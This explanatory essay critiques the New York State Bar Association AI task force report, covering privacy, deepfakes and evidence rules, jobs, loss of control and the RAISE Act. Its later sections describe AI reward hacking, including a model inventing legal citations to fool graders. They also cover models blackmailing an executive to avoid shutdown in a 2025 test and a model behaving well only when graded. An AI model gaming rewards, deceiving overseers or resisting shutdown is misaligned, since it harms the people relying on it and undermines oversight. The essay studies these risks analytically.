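Aggregated records can reveal much more than the same records do separately. A phone's location at night shows where its owner lives, and its location during the day shows where they work. Add a weekly visit to a clinic and a pharmacy purchase, and someone could guess the owner's illness. Investigators could always do this by hand for one suspect, but AI lets a company do it for millions of customers.

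The customer may not object if the company uses the profile to recommend a film, which the task force counts as a benefit. The company could also use the profile to work out the highest price the customer would pay. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. New York was the second city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. The vote fits the task force's recommendation that legislatures look for risks that existing law doesn't address.

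Public bodies have had trouble keeping track of their own AI systems. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit that criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which could mean more use of AI, better reporting or both. The year before, the Comptroller had found that the state government also lacked an effective framework for AI in its agencies.

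### What a closed system protects

The task force also raises a privacy concern about the text that lawyers type into chatbots. It points out that client information can reach ChatGPT indirectly, through a search engine, a plugin or another company's program that uses OpenAI's model. If OpenAI later trains a model on that text, the model might repeat a distinctive passage to a stranger.

As a remedy the task force suggests a "closed system", which takes anonymous queries and doesn't add them to the training data. This does address the risk of a model repeating a client's secrets. It leaves several others:

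- The provider may still store the text on its own servers, where hackers could steal it or a court could order its disclosure. The task force itself quotes a warning that intruders could gain "access into the mind of a lawyer" through a firm's searches.
- Removing a name doesn't always make a query anonymous. A question about the divorce of a brewery owner and a state senator could identify both.
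- Within a firm, a shared system might show one client's information to a lawyer who is working for another. The guidelines therefore tell lawyers to obtain an assurance that the provider will keep each client's information separate.

Keeping text out of the training data also doesn't create attorney-client privilege, which Judge Rakoff refused to apply to Bradley Heppner's chatbot documents. A closed system at a law firm doesn't protect people whose data a shop, an employer or the police have collected.

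The task force argues that existing law can deal with many of these problems, citing the Italian data protection authority's restrictions on ChatGPT and another chatbot, Replika. But the authority was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, a broad European Union privacy law with no general federal equivalent in the United States in 2024. Training American lawyers and regulators to apply existing law would therefore not have given them the same powers.

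### Deepfakes, elections and scams

The task force defines a deepfake as AI-generated content "that is indistinguishable from real content". This definition is too strict, because a fake that fools most people but not a forensic expert is still a deepfake. The task force says deepfakes are "particularly troubling" in elections and in scams against vulnerable people such as grandparents.

Voice-cloning programs analyse a recording of someone's voice and then speak any text in a close imitation of it. In January 2024 a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The news reports that the task force cites on election fakes date from February and March 2024, so they could show that fakes were circulating but not whether the fakes would affect the American election that November.

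In a grandparent scam, the caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money. The older version depended on a bad line and a confused listener. A cloned voice may convince even a careful grandparent, because people normally treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. Hanging up and ringing the grandchild's usual number is a good defence against both versions.

Banks have a similar problem with biometric authentication, and people can't change their faces as they can a stolen password. The task force counts the growing use of biometrics as an economic benefit, but under risks it cites a report about criminals who stole images of people's faces and used deepfakes to rob their bank accounts.

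The task force summarises three bills on fakes by Assemblyman Clyde Vanel, each with a different approach:

- The first would require political communications to disclose any AI-generated image or video. This would cover a harmless background picture but not a deceptive edit made by hand.
- The second would make it a felony to create and spread a fabricated recording within 60 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or unduly influence the result.
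- The third would punish people who create and publish harmful fabrications of an identifiable person without consent. It exempts anyone who passes on a fabrication that they did not create, even if they know it is false, so it would do little about the way misinformation spreads.

Later in April 2024, the state budget added a narrower disclosure requirement to New York's Election Law. It applies to materially deceptive media, not every AI-made image.

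### False evidence in court

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and a witness's testimony that "that's my husband's voice" is usually enough to meet it.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". The task force reports a proposal by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo to replace "accurate" with "reliable". Under the proposal, a party offering AI output would also have to describe the software and show that it had produced reliable results in the evidence at issue.

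The task force also discusses another Vanel bill, A 8110. It would require a party offering evidence that AI "processed" to show that this use of AI was reliable and accurate. For evidence that AI "created", the party would also need substantial support from independent evidence. The task force's summary merges these two requirements into one. When the task force wrote, the bill had no Assembly co-sponsor and no Senate sponsor.

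The task force says the two proposals attempt to deal with deepfakes. They are poorly suited to that, because they mostly concern evidence that a party admits came from AI. Someone who offers a fake recording claims it is real, so they have no reason to describe the software that made it.

The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has treated the two problems separately. As its chair, Judge Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee left the wording of Rule 901(b)(9) unchanged and drafted a new Rule 707 for acknowledged AI output. If a police officer ran a photograph through a face recognition program and told the jury about the match without knowing how the program works, Rule 707 would hold the match to the standards that apply to a human expert. The draft's explanatory note includes the question of whether the training data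 represented the relevant population, which makes biased data an issue for the court.

Public comment on Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 to ordinarily require an expert. In June the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

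Some have also discussed abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo that agreed the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but warned that abolishing it could make simple machine evidence harder to authenticate.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, with two steps. The party who calls an item fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. If they do, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. For example, if a wife offers a recording of her husband making a threat, he couldn't demand an inquiry merely by calling it a deepfake, but he might get one with a forensic report that found signs of editing. Her recognition of his voice would then ordinarily not be enough, since a good clone could have fooled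 her too.

The first step also limits the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain from being able to dismiss real recordings as fakes. Without this step, anyone with money could make an opponent pay to authenticate every photograph.

The committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve. Furman explains that courts have handled few suspected deepfakes, and that only fifteen judges reported such issues in a Federal Judicial Center survey. This is reasonable evidence that disputes over deepfakes are rare, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes went unnoticed. Critics also worry about the delay. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Grossman argues that judges need tools to keep an item from jurors when there is credible evidence that it is a deepfake, and the legal scholar Rebecca Delfino estimates that a rule would take at least three to five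 years.

The task force had expected rule-making to be slow and suggested that trial judges could work out an approach case by case in the meantime, as they had with social media evidence. More than two years later, federal courts are still handling the issue case by case.

### Jobs and skills

The task force writes that automation leads to "unemployment in various sectors" and devalues services that people used to provide, including legal services. It cites a *Forbes* article headlined "Not So Fast: Study Finds AI Job Displacement Likely Substantial, Yet Gradual". The article supports the claim that AI will displace workers, but the task force omits that the displacement would be gradual. Under benefits, it says that automation lets employees concentrate on more valuable work and creates well-paid jobs such as prompt engineer. The salary page it cites for this can show what such jobs pay,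 but not how many people have them.

Automating part of a job doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. Suppose ten junior lawyers spend 60 per cent of their time reviewing documents, and AI halves the time this takes. Seven lawyers could then do the same work. The firm might dismiss three, hire fewer graduates next year or cut its prices to attract more clients. It would need about 43 per cent more work to keep all ten busy.

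The evidence from 2026 points more to reduced hiring than to mass dismissal. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Neither finding proves that AI is the cause, since interest rates and demand for technology workers also changed around that time. Still, "Not So Fast" was a better guide to the first few years than the task force's plain statement about unemployment.

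Law may not follow the general pattern. Some legal work requires licensed lawyers, and they have to check what AI produces, so some of the time saved on drafting goes into reviewing it. But much of what junior lawyers do is reading and writing, which language models do well.

The "devaluing" of legal services comes partly from the same lower fees that would improve access to justice. If a complaint takes six hours at $300 an hour, the client pays $1,800. If AI cuts the work to one hour, the client pays $300 and the lawyer loses $1,500 unless work for other clients fills the time. The task force's guideline on fees adds to the pressure to lower them, because a lawyer's failure to use AI that would make the work substantially more efficient may count in deciding whether the fee was reasonable.

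The task force warns of "possible skill erosion", with people no longer knowing how to perform certain tasks. It cites an article whose headline is a question about whether this will happen. The concern is serious for lawyers and close to Wesson's worry in 2026 about training young lawyers. Junior lawyers learn to recognise a weak argument or a suspicious citation partly by doing the research and drafting that firms can now give to AI. The task force's guidelines depend on lawyers catching the software's mistakes, and lawyers who have never done the work themselves will probably be worse at that.

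## Advanced AI, safety and loss of human control

Lawyers who can no longer catch a program's mistakes have lost some control over it. The last risk on the list of the New York State Bar Association's task force is a far larger version of this, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. How likely that is depends partly on how capable AI can become. The task force sorts AI by capability into three types:

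- Narrow or weak AI does some tasks at least as well as a person, such as finding evidence in legal documents or reading MRI scans.
- General or strong AI "would do most if not all things better than a human could".
- Superintelligent AI would far outperform people across many areas.

The wording comes almost unchanged from a 2021 interview, Petrik's *Q and A with Maura Grossman*. Grossman, who later co-wrote the proposal on AI evidence, says there are "basically two types" of AI and adds that some people recognise a third. The task force dropped this qualification but kept a mistaken reference to programs that play "chess or AlphaGo" (AlphaGo is a program that plays Go).

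The interview took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and its categories fit language models badly because they mix breadth with skill. In April 2024 ChatGPT could attempt almost any written task but did few of them better than an expert, so it was too broad to be narrow AI and too weak to be general AI. General AI and superintelligence are also hard to separate. A system that far outperformed people in law, medicine and mathematics but couldn't drive a car might count as superintelligent without being general.

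The task force writes that general AI "does not yet exist", which was right in 2024. Whether it is still right as of December 2026 depends on how one reads the definition. The statement holds if physical work counts, since a language model can't repair a boiler or lift a patient. If only work at a computer counts, the statement is debatable, because today's AI systems excel at mathematics and programming, and the answer depends on whether "a human" means an average person or the best expert. A legislature that planned to act when general AI arrived would have trouble knowing when that was.

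### Science fiction, media hype or probable fact

The task force takes three positions on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The chapter on types of AI places superintelligence in "the science fiction realm", though it adds that some people see an upcoming existential threat. The survey of benefits and risks opens by attributing talk of an "existential crisis" to the media and pop culture, and promises to go beyond the hype. Nine pages later, the task force writes that the threat of AI beyond human understanding and control "has surfaced more as a probable fact".

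Nothing in between explains the change. The task force also doesn't discuss the public officials and technology experts who had suggested slowing or temporarily halting AI, although Alexander mentioned them when announcing the task force in 2023.

The report cites Caltech Science Exchange's public explainer *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* for "probable fact", but the explainer doesn't support the claim. It says experts still debate when and whether AI might grow beyond human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts that superintelligent AI will overtake humanity, but Caltech's researchers are "less convinced". One of them, the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa, says "I don't see this as a threat", though he says people will study the scenario even if its probability is small, because the harm would be so great.

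The task force's sentence can be read more charitably, because it mentions "understanding" as well as "control", and according to the Caltech explainer, people often can't interpret the patterns an AI model finds. So AI beyond human understanding already existed in 2024. But in the same explainer, the philosopher Adam Pham warns against reading fears about a hypothetical autonomous agent into existing tools, and the task force makes roughly this mistake.

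The task force also writes that AI "has been shown to behave unpredictably", citing *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a set of findings from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the President. The committee wrote only that "some have raised concerns" that more sophisticated AI could act unpredictably, and cited a *Forbes Advisor* list of AI statistics in a footnote.

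The claim is reasonable, but the task force had better evidence for it in the Caltech explainer. The explainer describes small changes to an image of a stop sign that made an AI system read it as a speed limit sign. A person might not notice the changes, so someone who tested the system on ordinary photographs could easily miss the fault.

The advisory committee, NAIAC, noted that experts disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. In a separate statement the same month, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), it said such arguments should not detract from existing risks or crowd out the benefits. The task force seems to have wanted a similar balance, but the committee achieved it without calling the threat hype or probable.

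### Weapons, power grids and chatbots

Most of the task force's safety concerns don't require general AI. The task force asks how people should respond when AI in a critical role fails and causes harm, but it answers only that the law struggles to assign liability. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, for example, the developer, the hospital and the doctor who relied on it might blame one another.

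The task force fears that military AI without adequate human control could cause "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that no commander intended. Requiring a person to approve each strike reduces this risk only if that person has the time and information to disagree. If the software flags a vehicle as hostile and the operator has five seconds to decide, for example, they have little chance to check whether the software is right.

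The task force says that criminals have used AI against power grids and water systems. Its source is a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "AI Helps U.S. Intelligence Track Hackers Targeting Critical Infrastructure", which suggests that the defenders were the ones using AI. The task force also lists real-time detection of cyber threats among AI's benefits. The ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, and the outcome may depend on whether defenders fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. Water companies with old equipment and few engineers are probably at a disadvantage.

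The task force cites a single 2023 *Euronews* report as evidence of a "disquieting increase" in psychological harm. The report concerns a man who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. One death can't show an increase or establish what caused it, but later events have supported the concern. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. The Caltech explainer notes that AI has also shown promise in detecting suicide risk from social media posts, so a chatbot's design and its responses to someone in distress matter a great deal.

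The sourcing is weakest for the moral claims. The task force writes that AI decisions "may not value human life" and cites an article about laziness, safety and loss of decision making in education. Its source for the danger of AI making moral decisions without empathy is a post on Medium, where anyone can publish. It also lists overdependence on AI as a safety risk because it can lead to the same loss of skills the task force counts among the economic harms.

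### Robot judges and Robodebt

The task force's most concrete discussion of handing decisions to machines concerns AI judges. The task force writes that Estonia planned in 2019 to use robot judges for small claims, and in the next sentence that the Estonian government called such reports misleading. The Estonian Ministry of Justice denied the plan more firmly than the report suggests. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), it blamed an article in *Wired* and said there had been no such project "or even an ambition". *Robot judge*, a page from the law firm Ellex, also says that Estonia has no AI judges in use.

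But the ministry did plan to automate its order for payment procedure, a simple way for creditors to claim money. One department of one courthouse handles these cases, which make up around half of all civil cases in Estonia. A court could therefore automate much of its work without a robot judge. The important question for debtors would be how easily they could object and reach a human.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when they can't do so easily. The task force mentions it in one sentence, saying that a system designed to assess government payments "has already failed". According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, the scheme compared people's tax returns with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, and generated a debt notice whenever the two differed. Robodebt was hardly AI, and it was not a court.

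The error came from averaging income over the year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and gets a bill.

According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*, the Robodebt scheme raised more than half a million inaccurate debts from 2016 to 2019. People had to prove that they did not owe the money, often by finding old payslips. Under a settlement in 2020, the government repaid more than A$751 million and paid A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people, or roughly A$280 each.

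Robodebt was under human oversight throughout, and officials could have switched it off at any time. The national ombudsman recommended improvements in April 2017, and a Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government put the scheme on hold. The responsible department chose to keep it running for more than two more years, until November 2019, a week after Victoria Legal Aid filed the case that established it was unlawful. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic, but this was still a loss of control in a political sense.

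The task force is cautiously open to AI arbitrators for small claims where both parties consent. It says that AI already mediates some disputes with the parties' consent, and that an AI judge might be less influenced by a law firm's reputation. Requiring consent is sensible, because the people who received Robodebt notices had never agreed to automated debt calculations. Consent protects people less, however, if the alternative is a two-year wait for a human judge.

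### The dispute over loss of control

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

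Suppose a company trains a model to write legal briefs and rewards briefs that graders rate as well supported, but the graders check only one citation in ten. The model can raise its score by citing real cases or by inventing cases that graders are unlikely to check. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it may strengthen both behaviors. The Caltech explainer calls behavior like inventing cases "reward-hacking" and gives the example of a robot that, rewarded for an environment free of messes, disables its own vision to avoid finding any.

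Getting from a model that cheats on briefs to an AI takeover would take several more steps. More capable systems would have to find ways to cheat that people can't detect, people would have to give those systems a great deal of authority, and the systems would then have to resist correction because it would lower their score. The last step is the most disputed.

There is some experimental evidence that AI systems may resist being shut down. An opinion piece on the website of the New York State AFL-CIO (2025), the state's labour federation, says that in experiments AI systems "often threaten engineers and lab employees to avoid being shut down". This probably refers to tests like those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where they could read that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an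 affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. "Often" is therefore accurate for this test, but the researchers had deliberately closed off easier options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The test shows that models could behave this way in 2025, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in real use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. On their account, a company wouldn't give an AI system a critical role until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in those roles first. They favour familiar controls such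 as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

The main disagreement is whether the lesser roles would expose the problem. A clumsy system would fail early, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but one that behaved well only when it was likely to be graded would pass, which is what worries Christiano. Robodebt also counts somewhat against the sceptics, because a government gave an unreliable system authority over hundreds of thousands of people and ignored early warnings.

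Engineers have built very capable AI systems without a good understanding of intelligence. Abu-Mostafa, himself a sceptic about the threat, says scientists "don't know why the neural networks are working as well as they are". This makes an older sceptical argument less convincing. Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* reports the view of Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, that people don't understand intelligence well enough to create a superintelligent AI.

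The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The task force's phrase "probable fact" overstated the evidence in 2024 and still does, but its other description, "science fiction", is now even harder to defend.

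### What the recommendations offer

Most of the task force's recommendations concern how lawyers behave and would do little to reduce these risks. For example, a lawyer who understands closed systems well enough to protect a client's secrets still can't tell whether a developer's next model will game its tests.

The task force's fourth recommendation is to match regulation to risk, with options ranging from detailed rules to self-regulation. The task force also warns that local, state and federal rules will probably be inadequate without international cooperation, because people can write an algorithm in one country, export it to a second and use its output in a third. This is especially relevant to loss of control, since a strict law in New York would not stop a developer elsewhere from building a dangerous system. But the task force's examples of risks to consider are job loss and misinformation,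 and it doesn't say what countries should cooperate on.

The report also advises regulators to focus on the effects of AI rather than on technical matters such as algorithms. This works well for hiring software, where an agency can count who gets the jobs, but badly for irreversible harm, because the regulator has to act before there is any effect to measure. The advisory committee's findings, which the task force cites only on AI's unpredictability, list several preventive measures, including licences for certain systems and "kill switches" for rogue AI.

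The task force's appendix covers Assemblyman Vanel's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which would require a licence from New York's Department of State for "high-risk" advanced systems. The definition includes any system whose capabilities can significantly harm a person's emotional, financial, physical, privacy or other interests, so a credit-scoring program or a dating app could easily qualify. The department would have discretion to refuse or revoke a licence, and the law's effect would depend heavily on whether the department had staff who could evaluate a model.

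Another Vanel bill would make users of certain systems swear an oath not to misuse them, but it would do nothing about a system that causes harm on its own. Vanel's proposed AI bill of rights would require systems to be tested before use and removed if they fail, and would give people the right to deal with a human instead. It would address a case like Robodebt much better than the licensing bill would. The task force endorsed none of these bills.

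The European Union's AI Act addresses advanced models more directly. As the task force explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The developer must then evaluate the model, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The task force doesn't give the threshold, which is 10^25 operations. It also expected the European Parliament to adopt the Act, though Parliament had done so three weeks earlier, and said that the law would not come into force for at least another two years. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

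### The RAISE Act

New York has since passed a law on the most advanced models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, quoted a warning about "losing control over general-purpose AI" in a 2025 press release on the New York State Senate's website. Technology industry groups opposed the bill in a letter on the R Street Institute's website (2025), arguing that the state should target specific misuse of AI instead of regulating the models in advance. Their position is close to the task force's advice to regulate effects.

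In 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would only have created a commission to study AI. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment brought the Act closer to California's law on the same subject. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

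The Act covers "frontier models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and so avoids having to define general AI. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with a trillion weights would therefore cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26). The threshold is easy to check, but it could miss a smaller model that later methods have made just as capable.

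All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also register with the state and, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, publish and follow a framework for managing risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists include "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a danger that the task force placed partly in science fiction.

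A critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a developer would not have to report a loss of control that hurt no one, although such a near miss could be the most useful warning. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. The Act will probably work mainly by making companies write down their safety plans and answer for departing from them.

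New York is still building the means to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, and Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

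The bar association does not appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act. Its AI committee has the authority to comment on proposed legislation, and the association has asked it to analyse tools that pose "societal and ethical risks". The office's rule-making is an obvious opportunity to do so.
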